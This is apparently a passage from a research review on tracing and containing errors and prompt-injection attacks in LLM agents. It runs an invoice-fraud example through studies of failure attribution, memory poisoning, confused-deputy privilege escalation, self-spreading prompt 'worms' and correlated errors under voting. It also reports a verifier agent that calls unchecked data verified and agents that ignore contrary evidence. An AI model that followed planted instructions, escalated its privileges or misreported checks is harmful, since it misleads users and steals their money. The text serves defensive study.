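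Suppose the supplier complains in May that it has received nothing for March or April. An investigator can start from the April payment and trace each wrong value back through its earlier sources. The account number in the payment call leads back to April's plan, then to the note, the March summary, the March plan and finally the invoice, where the trail inside the assistant ends.

Wang and colleagues write the result of such an investigation as an episode record:

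*E* = ⟨*O*, *I*ᴇ, *L*, *D*, *C*, *M*, *σ*, *U*⟩

Here *O* is the origin of the error, *I*ᴇ the requirements it affected, *L* the links that carried it forward, *D* any detections, *C* the responses, *M* the visible symptoms, *σ* the scale of the evaluation and *U* the remaining uncertainty. The investigator also notes when each event happened in the agent's work, such as while planning or checking, and which part of the system it affected, such as the agent's knowledge or an outside service. The written protocol adds further fields, including one for contrary evidence. For the invoice assistant, the main entries might be:

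| What to find | Entry for the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Symptom (*M*) | Two payments to account X, in March and April |
| Earliest deviation (*O*) | The March plan gives account X as the supplier's |
| Requirement affected (*I*ᴇ) | The assistant may pay only the supplier who issued the invoice |
| State that carried the error (*L*) | March plan, summary, note, April plan, payment call |
| Evidence against it | The genuine April invoice shows the supplier's old account |
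| Detection (*D*) | None: the assistant remarked that the numbers differed but alerted nobody |
| Response (*C*) | None: it used the number in its notes |
| Effects outside the agent | The fraudster has the money, and the ledger shows both invoices as settled |
| Uncertainty (*U*) | Whether March's plan would have been wrong without the instruction added to the invoice |

Wang and colleagues require investigators to record the exact step or log line for each event, so that others can check it. They also mark each link as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesised. The logs show that the April session loaded the note, so the investigator can mark that as observed. The claim that the added instruction changed the March plan is a hypothesis until someone reruns the March task without the instruction, preferably many times.

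The protocol divides the origins of errors into seven kinds: defective specifications, fabrications, misread or dropped observations, wrong decisions, and faults in interfaces, the environment or coordination. None of these is specific to deception. An altered invoice and an outdated web page could both count as environmental faults, which is why a company investigating attacks should record separately whether someone intended the error.

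### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues used the record to analyse 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass one another tasks and results. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failures on question-answering benchmarks, and the other seven came from another collection, MAD. Claude, a language model, read each run's log and filled in the protocol's 38 fields.

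Errors in the Who&When runs usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' knowledge of the task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page had shown. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of origins, fabrications for 26%, and misread or dropped observations for 11%. The agents kept and reused the wrong state in 74 runs.

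In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of those runs (88%). Agents received it but never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. In one case, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, but only four removed part of the wrong state and none removed all of it. Typically, agents stuck in a loop made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in a different form.

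The annotator also assessed which controls could have helped. An independent judge that read the unused evidence ranked first, as it could have helped in 74% of runs, followed by a task description fixed at the start, at 67%. These are opinions based on the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

The study has no figures for agreement between human annotators using the protocol, and the model rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. Wang and colleagues prepared 203 logs, left out the longest ones, and annotated 96 before their budget ran out. They excluded one of the 96 from the results because its final answer was correct.

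Every run in the results had failed, so the 72% figure can't show how much more likely an agent is to fail when it ignores contrary evidence. Agents in successful runs may ignore such evidence just as often. Evidence against an error is also easier to recognise once you know the outcome.

No attacker provoked these failures either. Errors would probably persist in the same way under attack, because once a false belief is in a plan, the harness copies and summarises it the same way regardless of who caused it. MemoryDojo supports this by showing that one hostile input can affect many later sessions. Agents that change their next action but keep a false belief would probably do the same after being deceived.

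The finding that errors start early may not hold for attacks, because an attacker can choose when to act. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of research agents, false documents were most effective when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. The 72% figure also needs to be tested under attack, because an attacker can suppress contrary evidence. The fraudster, for example, controls the supplier's mailbox and can delete a correction before it reaches the company. Researchers would also have to measure how often agents notice attacks separately from how often they notice accidental errors, because attackers try to avoid detection.

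### The earliest deviation and the decisive step

In Who&When, people labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the step that, if corrected, would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the earliest point where the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. Claude did not use the human labels while annotating, so its annotations can be compared with them.

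The origin of the error and the decisive step were the same in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37 runs, the origin came before the decisive step, by a median of three steps. Usually the plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the decisive step. In the other 11 runs, the origin came after the step labelled decisive. In most of these, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

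In the invoice example, the assistant first deviates in the March plan, perhaps at the fourth step. If someone corrected the account number there and let the assistant continue, the altered invoice would still be in the context, so the model might copy the false number again when it fills in the payment at the thirtieth step. Correcting the payment call would fix the March run, although the error began 26 steps earlier. An investigator needs the earlier step to understand the error and the later one to decide where a check would have stopped the payment.

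A run may have more than one decisive step. The company might have prevented the failure just by removing the invoice from the mailbox, checking the plan or blocking the payment. In 34 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues also found a second, causally independent fault that led to the failure.

In some runs, an agent is labelled as responsible for something the harness did. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, an agent other than the orchestrator is labelled as responsible. This finding came from a text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. An investigator should therefore check that the agent produced the wrong output before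 asking why it did.

### Why restoring the agent may not repair the harm

A company that finds an error may want to restore the agent to a state saved before the error occurred. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state, which restoring one agent would not have reset.

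Even in the 35 runs, someone would have had to notice the error and know which state to restore. For only one run did the annotator name saved states as a control that would have both observed and reached the error, presumably because a saved copy can undo an error but can't reveal it.

If the company restores the invoice assistant to its state before it opened the altered invoice, the invoice will still be in the mailbox. The assistant will open it again and may make the same payment.

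Restoring an agent also leaves its effects on other systems in place. Wang and colleagues describe a test in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would not change the account's name back. Their 95 runs included no such effects, so we can't tell from the study how often restoration would leave damage behind.

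Restoration can add to the harm. If the harness returns the assistant to a state from before a payment, the assistant has no record of a payment the bank has already made. Conventional software avoids paying twice by giving each request an identifier, which lets the bank reject a repeat. An agent's model writes the request again, perhaps with a different reference, so an identifier based on the first request may not match the second. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which retrying after losing a confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. The company should therefore ask the bank which payments went through before it restarts the assistant.

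### Finding where an attack entered the program

The episode record shows how an error moved through the agent's work, but whoever repairs the software also needs to know which part of the program let the hostile content in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool for finding this "compromise entry point", which the paper defines as the function call in the source code that first returned the malicious data.

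One case concerns GPT-Researcher, a program that searches for information and writes reports. A user received a report with false information about one topic. The program's log was detailed enough for an analyst to rule out hallucination and altered web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the user's own collection. But the log didn't record individual function calls. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted data, and the log helped to eliminate only 377 of them. Inspecting the rest by hand would have taken hours.

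Origin works in four stages:

1. It traces how data returned by each call could flow through the program's variables.
2. The developers label the functions that use outside sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. In the five applications tested, 2.4% to 8.9% of functions needed a label.
3. Fixed rules use the labels to group functions by their role, such as receiving requests, planning and acting, recalling memory, or assembling prompts.
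4. The analyst asks whether data can flow from one group to another, for example from memory into a prompt, and then narrows the search to particular variables.

Memory poisoning requires two such searches, because the attacker's session and the victim's are separate. In Quivr, an assistant that stores past conversations, the first search led from the attacker's chat message to a database table, and the second led from that table to the reply in the victim's session. The analyst identified the function that received chat messages as the entry point.

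Cai and colleagues tested the tool on eight incidents in five applications. The incidents included indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory and poisoned document collections. In every incident, the analyst narrowed the candidates to one, which was the correct entry point. This took two queries in five incidents and four in the other three. The first query reduced the part of the data-flow graph left to inspect by 64% to 94%. The grouping of functions was less accurate, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88, but its mistakes did not prevent the analyst from finding the entry points.

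They also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct start and end of each path. Joern and CodeQL did not connect the two in any of the eight incidents. Pysa found one call on the correct path in a single incident.

Eight successes in eight attempts is encouraging, but a true success rate of about 70% could also produce that result, even if the incidents were a random sample. The paper's only study with outside participants tested how well four people labelled functions, so it doesn't show whether other analysts would find the entry points as reliably. Origin identifies a line of code, not the hostile document itself. If the program logged what it passed to that call, the analyst can find the file and remove it. Otherwise, the developers learn where to add a log entry for the next incident.

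Origin is designed for programs whose source code fixes the order of the steps. The invoice assistant's model chooses each tool call during the run, so the source code can't show which call brought in the altered invoice. To find out, the company would need a log of each call and its full result from the March run.

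## How errors spread from agent to agent

Suppose the company replaces its invoice assistant with three agents. A mail agent opens emails and attachments and reports what they contain. A checking agent compares each report with the register of approvals. A payment agent, the only one that can use the payment tool, pays whatever the checking agent passes on. Each agent relies on the one before it, so the false account number can still reach the bank, even though the fraudster can write only to the mail agent, which can't pay anyone. The payment agent will never have seen the invoice the number came from.

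### What a claim loses and gains on the way

The mail agent might reduce the altered invoice to the line "Supplier's bank details: account X". This line doesn't show whether the number came from an attachment or from the finance department's own list. The summary in March also dropped the source, but a single agent can at least open the invoice again. The payment agent can't, because it has no access to the mailbox.

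Two agents can also interpret the same message differently. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean that the substation is repaired and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand then causes a worse blackout.

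A claim may gain authority as it passes between agents, even as its source is lost. Damianakis and Psounis rank messages from subordinate agents as having no authority, but agents don't reliably treat them that way. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that the failure occurs when one agent accepts another's message as trusted reasoning by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that this happens because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, and requests from other agents often arrive as prompts.

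Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found a simple case of this among agents that write code together. The agents noticed a bug when the code had no comments, but overlooked the bug and went on to the next task when the code included a comment that it had been corrected. Such comments could mislead all six systems in the study. The word "verified" in a message from the checking agent might have the same effect on the payment agent.

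However, relaying a claim doesn't always make it more convincing. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a researcher agent retrieves documents, a validator reviews the task and an executor carries it out. They planted a forged approval in a document, and the researcher's summary carried it to the validator. The validator, which ran on a Gemma 4 model, approved none of the 24 unsafe tasks in any of three repetitions. But it found the approval so suspicious that it also blocked the 36 legitimate tasks 49% of the time. When Safin and colleagues added a step that removed the forged claim, that share fell to 7%, but the validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe trials, apparently because it no longer had the forgery as a warning. At the invoice company, a validator that reacted to forgeries this way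 would stop the fraudster but also leave many genuine suppliers unpaid.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared routes of attack in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Hostile text in messages between agents made the receiving agent exceed its permitted role in 31% of attempts. The rate was higher for hostile text in tool outputs (43%) and lower for attacks on how the orchestrator coordinates the other agents (28%) and for hostile text typed by the user (19%).

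Paul and Nandy tested three old models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. These rates describe a bad case because they are the highest among the three models and because attacks that failed in early rounds were revised. An outsider may also have to compromise the sending agent before it sends hostile messages. If that happened in 43% of attempts and the message then worked in 31%, the whole attack would succeed in about 13%, assuming the two steps were independent.

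### The confused deputy

A payment agent that sends money to the fraudster on the mail agent's word is a confused deputy, as the single assistant was. Hardy first described the problem in conventional software. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set *R* of permissions, where each pair in *R* names someone and a resource they may use. A confused deputy acts on a request when

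(requester, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In the paper's example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent does have access to the database, so it answers. It should have applied the employee's permissions instead of its own.

The requester can also be another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrated this with a search agent that had no access to a front door's lock but could message an agent that did. A malicious search agent got the lock agent to open the door. An honest search agent could do the same after reading hostile text in a search result, so the attacker didn't need to control any of the agents.

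*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a path that is close to the invoice case:

1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains a request for a payment.
3. It passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user had allowed it only to read.
4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
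5. The payment service confirms who is calling and pays.

The payment service can identify the finance agent as the caller, but it can't detect that a line in an email prompted the call. Verifying each agent's identity would not have stopped this payment, because every agent was genuine. The user's request limited *A*, the specification's set of authorised actions, to reading and summarising. That limit was lost at the third step, and the finance agent worked with the larger *A* that its own credentials allowed.

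The paper also explains why the problem is harder with agents than in an operating system. A model's decision depends on its prompt and can vary from run to run, whereas an ordinary program follows fixed rules. Authority passes through people, operators, agents and services, so no single component has a record of the whole chain. The hostile request is part of a document, rather than an explicit call that a program could refuse.

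*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a confused deputy of this kind can occur only where agents are allowed to delegate tasks to one another. The report also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to the new agent. To know what its mail agent can do, a company must therefore also check the permissions of every agent that the mail agent can instruct or create.

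In a second experiment, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that forged an approval for every task. With no other check in place, the executor carried out every unsafe action. The experiment shows that separating roles does little to protect an executor that relies entirely on another agent's review. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because the design guaranteed the result.

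Tests of the individual agents could easily miss this, because the mail agent correctly reports what the invoice contains and the payment agent correctly pays what the checking agent approves. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) question whether evidence about single components is valid for the assembled system. They add that delegation between agents speeds up activity, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences.

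### Instructions that agents pass on

The fraudster's line is meant to trigger one payment. Other hostile texts also get each agent to pass them on to other agents, and researchers compare these texts to computer worms. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces this research back to Morris II, an early demonstration that such text could spread between applications built on generative AI.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested how text that copies itself spreads among the agents of a single application. The first agent read a hostile email, web page or PDF, and the others refined its output in turn. Self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often when the agents could see only part of the earlier messages than when they shared the full history. With partial histories, the text stopped spreading if a single agent failed to pass it on. Text that didn't copy itself rarely got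 past the second agent.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The text reached all 10 agents of the smallest town in 4.7 turns on average and all 50 of the largest in about 11. The spread was close to exponential at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained, a pattern called logistic growth. The spread soon died out when the text didn't rank highly in the agents' memory.

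GPT-4o, the stronger model in these tests, was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the hostile text. But once compromised, GPT-4o was more useful to the attacker because it followed the instructions in the text more accurately. GPT-3.5 often garbled the text or made mistakes in carrying it out.

Both models are now old, and newer work has extended the attack. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* examines spread across different agent platforms and reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems. Integrity controls usually restrict who may change a file, but an agent can be compromised just by opening one. *AgentWorm* (2026) found that the text spread less far along a route where agents had to reword it, because each rewording degraded its meaning. Rewording also makes the text harder to find, since a search for the exact original will miss the altered copies.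 These experiments don't show how often self-spreading text reaches agents in ordinary use or how common it could become.

The agents would pass on an altered account number without any such instruction, because reporting bank details is part of their job.

### Predicting how far an error travels

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict the spread of an error from measurements of the individual agents. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), starts with pairs of runs, one on an original input and one on the same input with an added error. Another language model, the observer, scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 to 1 on each of four channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

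REPA then describes each agent *v* with two equations:

*x*ᵥ(in) = *A*ᵥ *f*ᵥ

*x*ᵥ(out) = *M*ᵥ *x*ᵥ(in)

Here *f*ᵥ lists the discrepancies that reach the agent from the source and from other agents. The matrix *A*ᵥ (unrelated to the *A* of the specification) describes how they combine into a discrepancy in the agent's input, and *M*ᵥ describes how strongly the agent's output changes in response. With four channels, *M*ᵥ can also represent how a factual error in the input makes the output less relevant.

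Yu and colleagues estimated both matrices from one set of questions and then kept them fixed. To predict a new run, REPA needs only the discrepancy at the source and the order in which the agents work. It calculates the first agent's output, uses that as input to the next, and continues through the last agent. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, REPA treats every call as a separate step, so the calculation has no loops.

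With a single channel, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose a discrepancy of 0.6 enters the mail agent, and the mail, checking and payment agents have responses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If each passes its whole output to the next, the final discrepancy is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216.

Suppose the payment agent also receives the mail agent's report directly and gives it the same weight as the checking agent's message. The mail agent's output has a discrepancy of 0.54 and the checking agent's has 0.432. Their average is 0.486, which the payment agent's response reduces to 0.243.

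The extra message makes the result worse because it bypasses the checking agent, which removes a fifth of the discrepancy it receives. Bypassing the checking agent would help if it enlarged errors, meaning it had a response above 1. So whether a shortcut between agents is dangerous depends on the agent it skips.

A final value of 0.216 measures how much the output changes, not a 21.6% chance of a wrong payment. A small change may be harmless, or it may be a wrong digit in an account number. REPA also assumes that effects add up in proportion, which doesn't fit every system. If five agents vote and one is misled, the outcome may not change, but a model that gives each vote equal weight predicts a fifth of the full effect.

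Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. They ran these with three Qwen models on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents. They measured how well REPA ranked the test conditions by measured spread using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. REPA averaged 0.84 over the three models. A regression that predicted the discrepancy at the end directly from the discrepancy at the source, ignoring the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

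REPA predicted the size of the effect less well. Its mean error was 0.22 to 0.24 on channels that run only from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. A company could use it to compare two arrangements of agents, but not to predict how much of an error will get through.

The same was true on ErrPropBench-10, which Yu and colleagues built from seven fields of knowledge, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and three existing sets of multi-step questions. Of its 1,500 questions, the ones used for fitting share no source facts with the ones used for testing. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA's mean error was only 0.02 for DNA but 0.39 for photosynthesis, although the ranking for photosynthesis was still good.

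The scores depend on the observer, which agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors and moderately on hallucination. But this agreement test doesn't validate the scores behind the prediction results. Those came from an earlier procedure, in which the observer was given information about the injected error and instructed not to treat it as evidence.

The errors were small, fluent edits made by a language model, such as a changed name, date or quantity. No attacker optimised them. The results may carry over to an altered account number, which is the same kind of edit. They are weaker evidence about text that an attacker has revised until it gets past a particular agent, because the agent's response to such text could be much higher than REPA estimated.

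REPA's measurements can also help an investigator find where a problem began. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent, then tried to identify it from the changes in all the agents' outputs. They found it in 77% of cases when they subtracted the changes each agent had inherited, and in 43% when they did not.

### When a vote helps

The company might instead give each invoice to five agents and pay only the account that most of them report. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

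10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If five agents make errors independently, each 20% of the time, a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 5.8%. But if all the errors come from a hostile input that misleads either all five agents or none, the majority is wrong as often as a single agent, 20% of the time. The other four agents then add cost without reducing errors.

Real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases. If a common cause misleads all five agents 10% of the time, and independent mistakes bring each agent's total error rate to 20%, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. Voting can also raise the error rate. If an attacker finds a text that misleads each agent independently 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time.

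Experiments by Yu and colleagues show that a factual error lowers accuracy much more when it reaches several agents through a shared input. When the error reached only one agent, accuracy over the six workflows fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When it reached all the agents that read the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow when no error was introduced, but it still lost between 21 and 33 points when all these agents received the error.

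Agents can share a weakness as well as an input. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. In their example, five fraud-detection agents are variants of one base model, which misclassifies a certain pattern of language. When criminals start to use that pattern, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed 99.9% of the time, although the companies have disclosed no direct relationship between the models. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so giving every agent a more accurate model could lower each agent's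 error rate but make the remaining errors more alike.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among these at random, the most common choice would have drawn about 23% of the models. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, but a company that relies on a vote among models has no answer key and would see only a nearly unanimous result.

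A company choosing models for a vote should therefore test them together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a suitable measure. It takes pairs of answers from two models in which at least one is wrong, and calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. If this share is low, the models will often disagree when one of them is wrong.

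These studies used exam-style questions, so they don't show that models that share errors also fall for the same attacks. Using different models would not help much with the altered invoice, because five unrelated models would all correctly read account X from it. Their votes would be informative only if some of the agents checked an independent source.

Agents can also lose their independence by talking to one another. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to agree with one another, and that the pressure to agree grows as more of them do. This happens even in a vote if the agents can see how the others voted. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost none of the group's errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models give more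 persuasive reasons, so the others are more likely to defer. The company should therefore collect the five answers before any agent sees another's.

### Chains, hierarchies, debates and meshes

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of arranging agents by making one agent faulty in each of six systems. They ran the systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat groups, where all the agents exchange messages in both directions, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent directs or judges the others. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2%, for two ways of introducing errors) but still ranks them as the most resilient.

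Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of an answer from agents working on the same problem, so hierarchy itself may not be the cause. One of their two hierarchical systems is a debate in which a judge chooses between two sides. The company's three agents do different jobs, so an orchestrator placed above them would still receive only one account number. The comparison also can't separate the effect of structure from that of the particular designs, because it has only two systems for each arrangement, with different roles in each.

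Hierarchies are vulnerable to errors at the top, which affect every agent below. MetaGPT is a chain of agents modelled on a software company, in which a product manager gives the engineer its task. Its coding score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Paul and Nandy likewise found that more of their attack routes targeted the orchestrator than any other agent.

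Connecting every agent to every other doesn't reliably protect them either. In HotpotQA tests by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a mesh running on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38% to 8% when its agents shared a false input. The accuracy of a feedback loop with the same model fell only from 34% to 28%. Huang and colleagues' flat groups did better than this mesh, but they had only one faulty agent, so the others could still contribute sound information.

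Chains did worst in Huang and colleagues' tests, but in Lee and Tiwari's, hostile text spread less easily through a chain with partial histories. These results appear to conflict, but the first study tracked bugs and the second tracked self-spreading instructions. A bug written by one agent stays in the code unless someone removes it, and few agents in a chain are in a position to do so. A self-spreading instruction survives only if every agent passes it on. If each of five agents did so 80% of the time, it would get through the chain in about 33% of cases. The false account number behaves more like the bug.

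*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes earlier measurements in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among agents that worked independently and 4.4 among agents with a central coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines two such factors. One is the group's error rate divided by a single agent's, and the other estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The first could reach 17.2 only if a single agent failed in fewer than 6% of tasks, because a group can't fail in more than 100% of them. So the quoted factors don't show that a group fails 17 times as often as one agent on ordinary tasks. The lower factor for agents with a coordinator does agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that a central agent that sees the others' work can limit the damage.

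An added error occasionally improved the result. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, an obvious bug prompted a second agent to ask for a correction, and the first agent then also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. Errors that looked like correct code did more damage than syntax errors, and in some systems a message with many errors did less damage than one with fewer, because the other agents noticed the problem. A fraudster will therefore try to avoid errors that attract attention.

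More discussion didn't help the agents recover. When Huang and colleagues injected errors into Camel, a system of two agents that take turns, conversations that produced working code averaged 8.9 rounds and those that failed averaged 11.6. The failed conversations probably involved harder tasks.

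## Classifying a failure

If the invoice company has fifty misdirected payments, it needs to group them as well as find out what happened in each case, so that it can see which weakness costs it most and compare its experience with that of other companies. Several organisations publish categories for such failures, but they don't all classify the same thing. For example, the altered invoice could correctly be labelled an email attack in one scheme, a poisoned memory in another and a missing check in a third.

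### What each scheme sorts

Microsoft's red team published a taxonomy of agents' failure modes in April 2025 and added seven categories in June 2026. The Google DeepMind paper *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, March 2026) sorts hostile content into six classes. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of web application security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.

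Two other schemes cover machine learning in general: NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods from the US research organisation MITRE. Microsoft says ATLAS grew out of a matrix of security failures that Microsoft compiled in 2020 with MITRE and eleven other organisations.

The remaining two are based on records of failures. Cemri and colleagues built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from logs of multi-agent runs. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) uses problem reports and fixes from 40 software projects.

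| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the categories come from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ways an agent can go wrong or come under attack | Interviews, consultation within Microsoft, and red-team tests |
| AI Agent Traps | Hostile content, by the part of the agent it targets | Published research |
| OWASP Top 10 | The risks its contributors consider most serious | Expert judgement and known incidents |
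| NIST | Attacks, by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of learning they target | Published research |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Incidents and demonstrations |
| MAST | Failures of multi-agent systems | Coded logs of runs |
| Shah and colleagues | Faults in agent software, with symptoms and root causes recorded separately | Coded issues and pull requests |

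The first edition of Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* was based largely on judgement. It describes interviews with outside practitioners, followed by consultation with teams across the company. The announcement also mentions a catalogue of failures from the red team's own tests. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, such as hallucination, which matter more in agents.

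The second edition draws on twelve months of tests against deployed systems. Microsoft says the tests confirmed some of the earlier predictions and disproved others. Its testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests or how often each problem occurred, so readers can't tell how many cases support each new category.

The six classes in *AI Agent Traps* correspond to an agent's perception, reasoning, memory and learning, actions, interactions with other agents, and human overseer. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap. One reason is that the subtypes are defined in different ways. "Web-standard obfuscation" describes where an attacker hides an instruction, while "data exfiltration trap" describes what the instruction achieves, so a hidden instruction to steal data belongs to both.

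The evidence for the six classes is also uneven. The paper calls the classes about groups of agents and human overseers more theoretical than some of the others. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, quotes Franklin as writing that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, since a proof of concept shows that an attack is possible without showing that anyone uses it.

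Shah and colleagues collected 13,602 closed issues and merged pull requests about bugs, using a language model to filter out other items. They drew a random sample of 385 with the same proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications as the whole collection. Two of the researchers read the sample in batches of 25 and identified 34 types of fault. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in software that a project relied on (21.9%).

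A sample of 385 can estimate such shares to within about five percentage points. But it contains an average of only about eleven examples per type of fault, so the rarer types may be poorly defined. The sample also favours faults that somebody could repair. It would rarely include a model's tendency to follow instructions in an invoice, because changing a project's code doesn't remove that tendency.

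### Whether two people would choose the same label

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder labels 80% of incidents "prompt injection" and the rest "other", and they agree on 80% of incidents. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because both coders use one label most of the time, which makes chance agreement common.

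Cemri and colleagues report high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.88) for MAST, which sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups. Shah and colleagues object that MAST doesn't link failures to the components responsible. In their own study, two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.32 when they first judged which projects to include, and 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria.

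These figures concern the selection of projects. The two people who coded the faults discussed and settled their disagreements after each batch. This makes the final labels more consistent but doesn't show whether an outsider would choose the same ones. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, who rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and 83.8% of them found that the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. This supports the taxonomy's coverage, but two developers who approve of it might still label the same bug differently.

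### Microsoft's seven additions in the strict sense

Avizienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from correct service. By that definition, most of the seven "failure modes" that Microsoft added are faults, vulnerabilities or errors rather than failures.

| Microsoft's category | What it covers | Closest strict term | Where one could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside plugin, tool server or prompt template contains hostile instructions | External fault | Once the company installs the component, the fault is inside the system |
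| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's final goal | Error | The instructions themselves are a fault |
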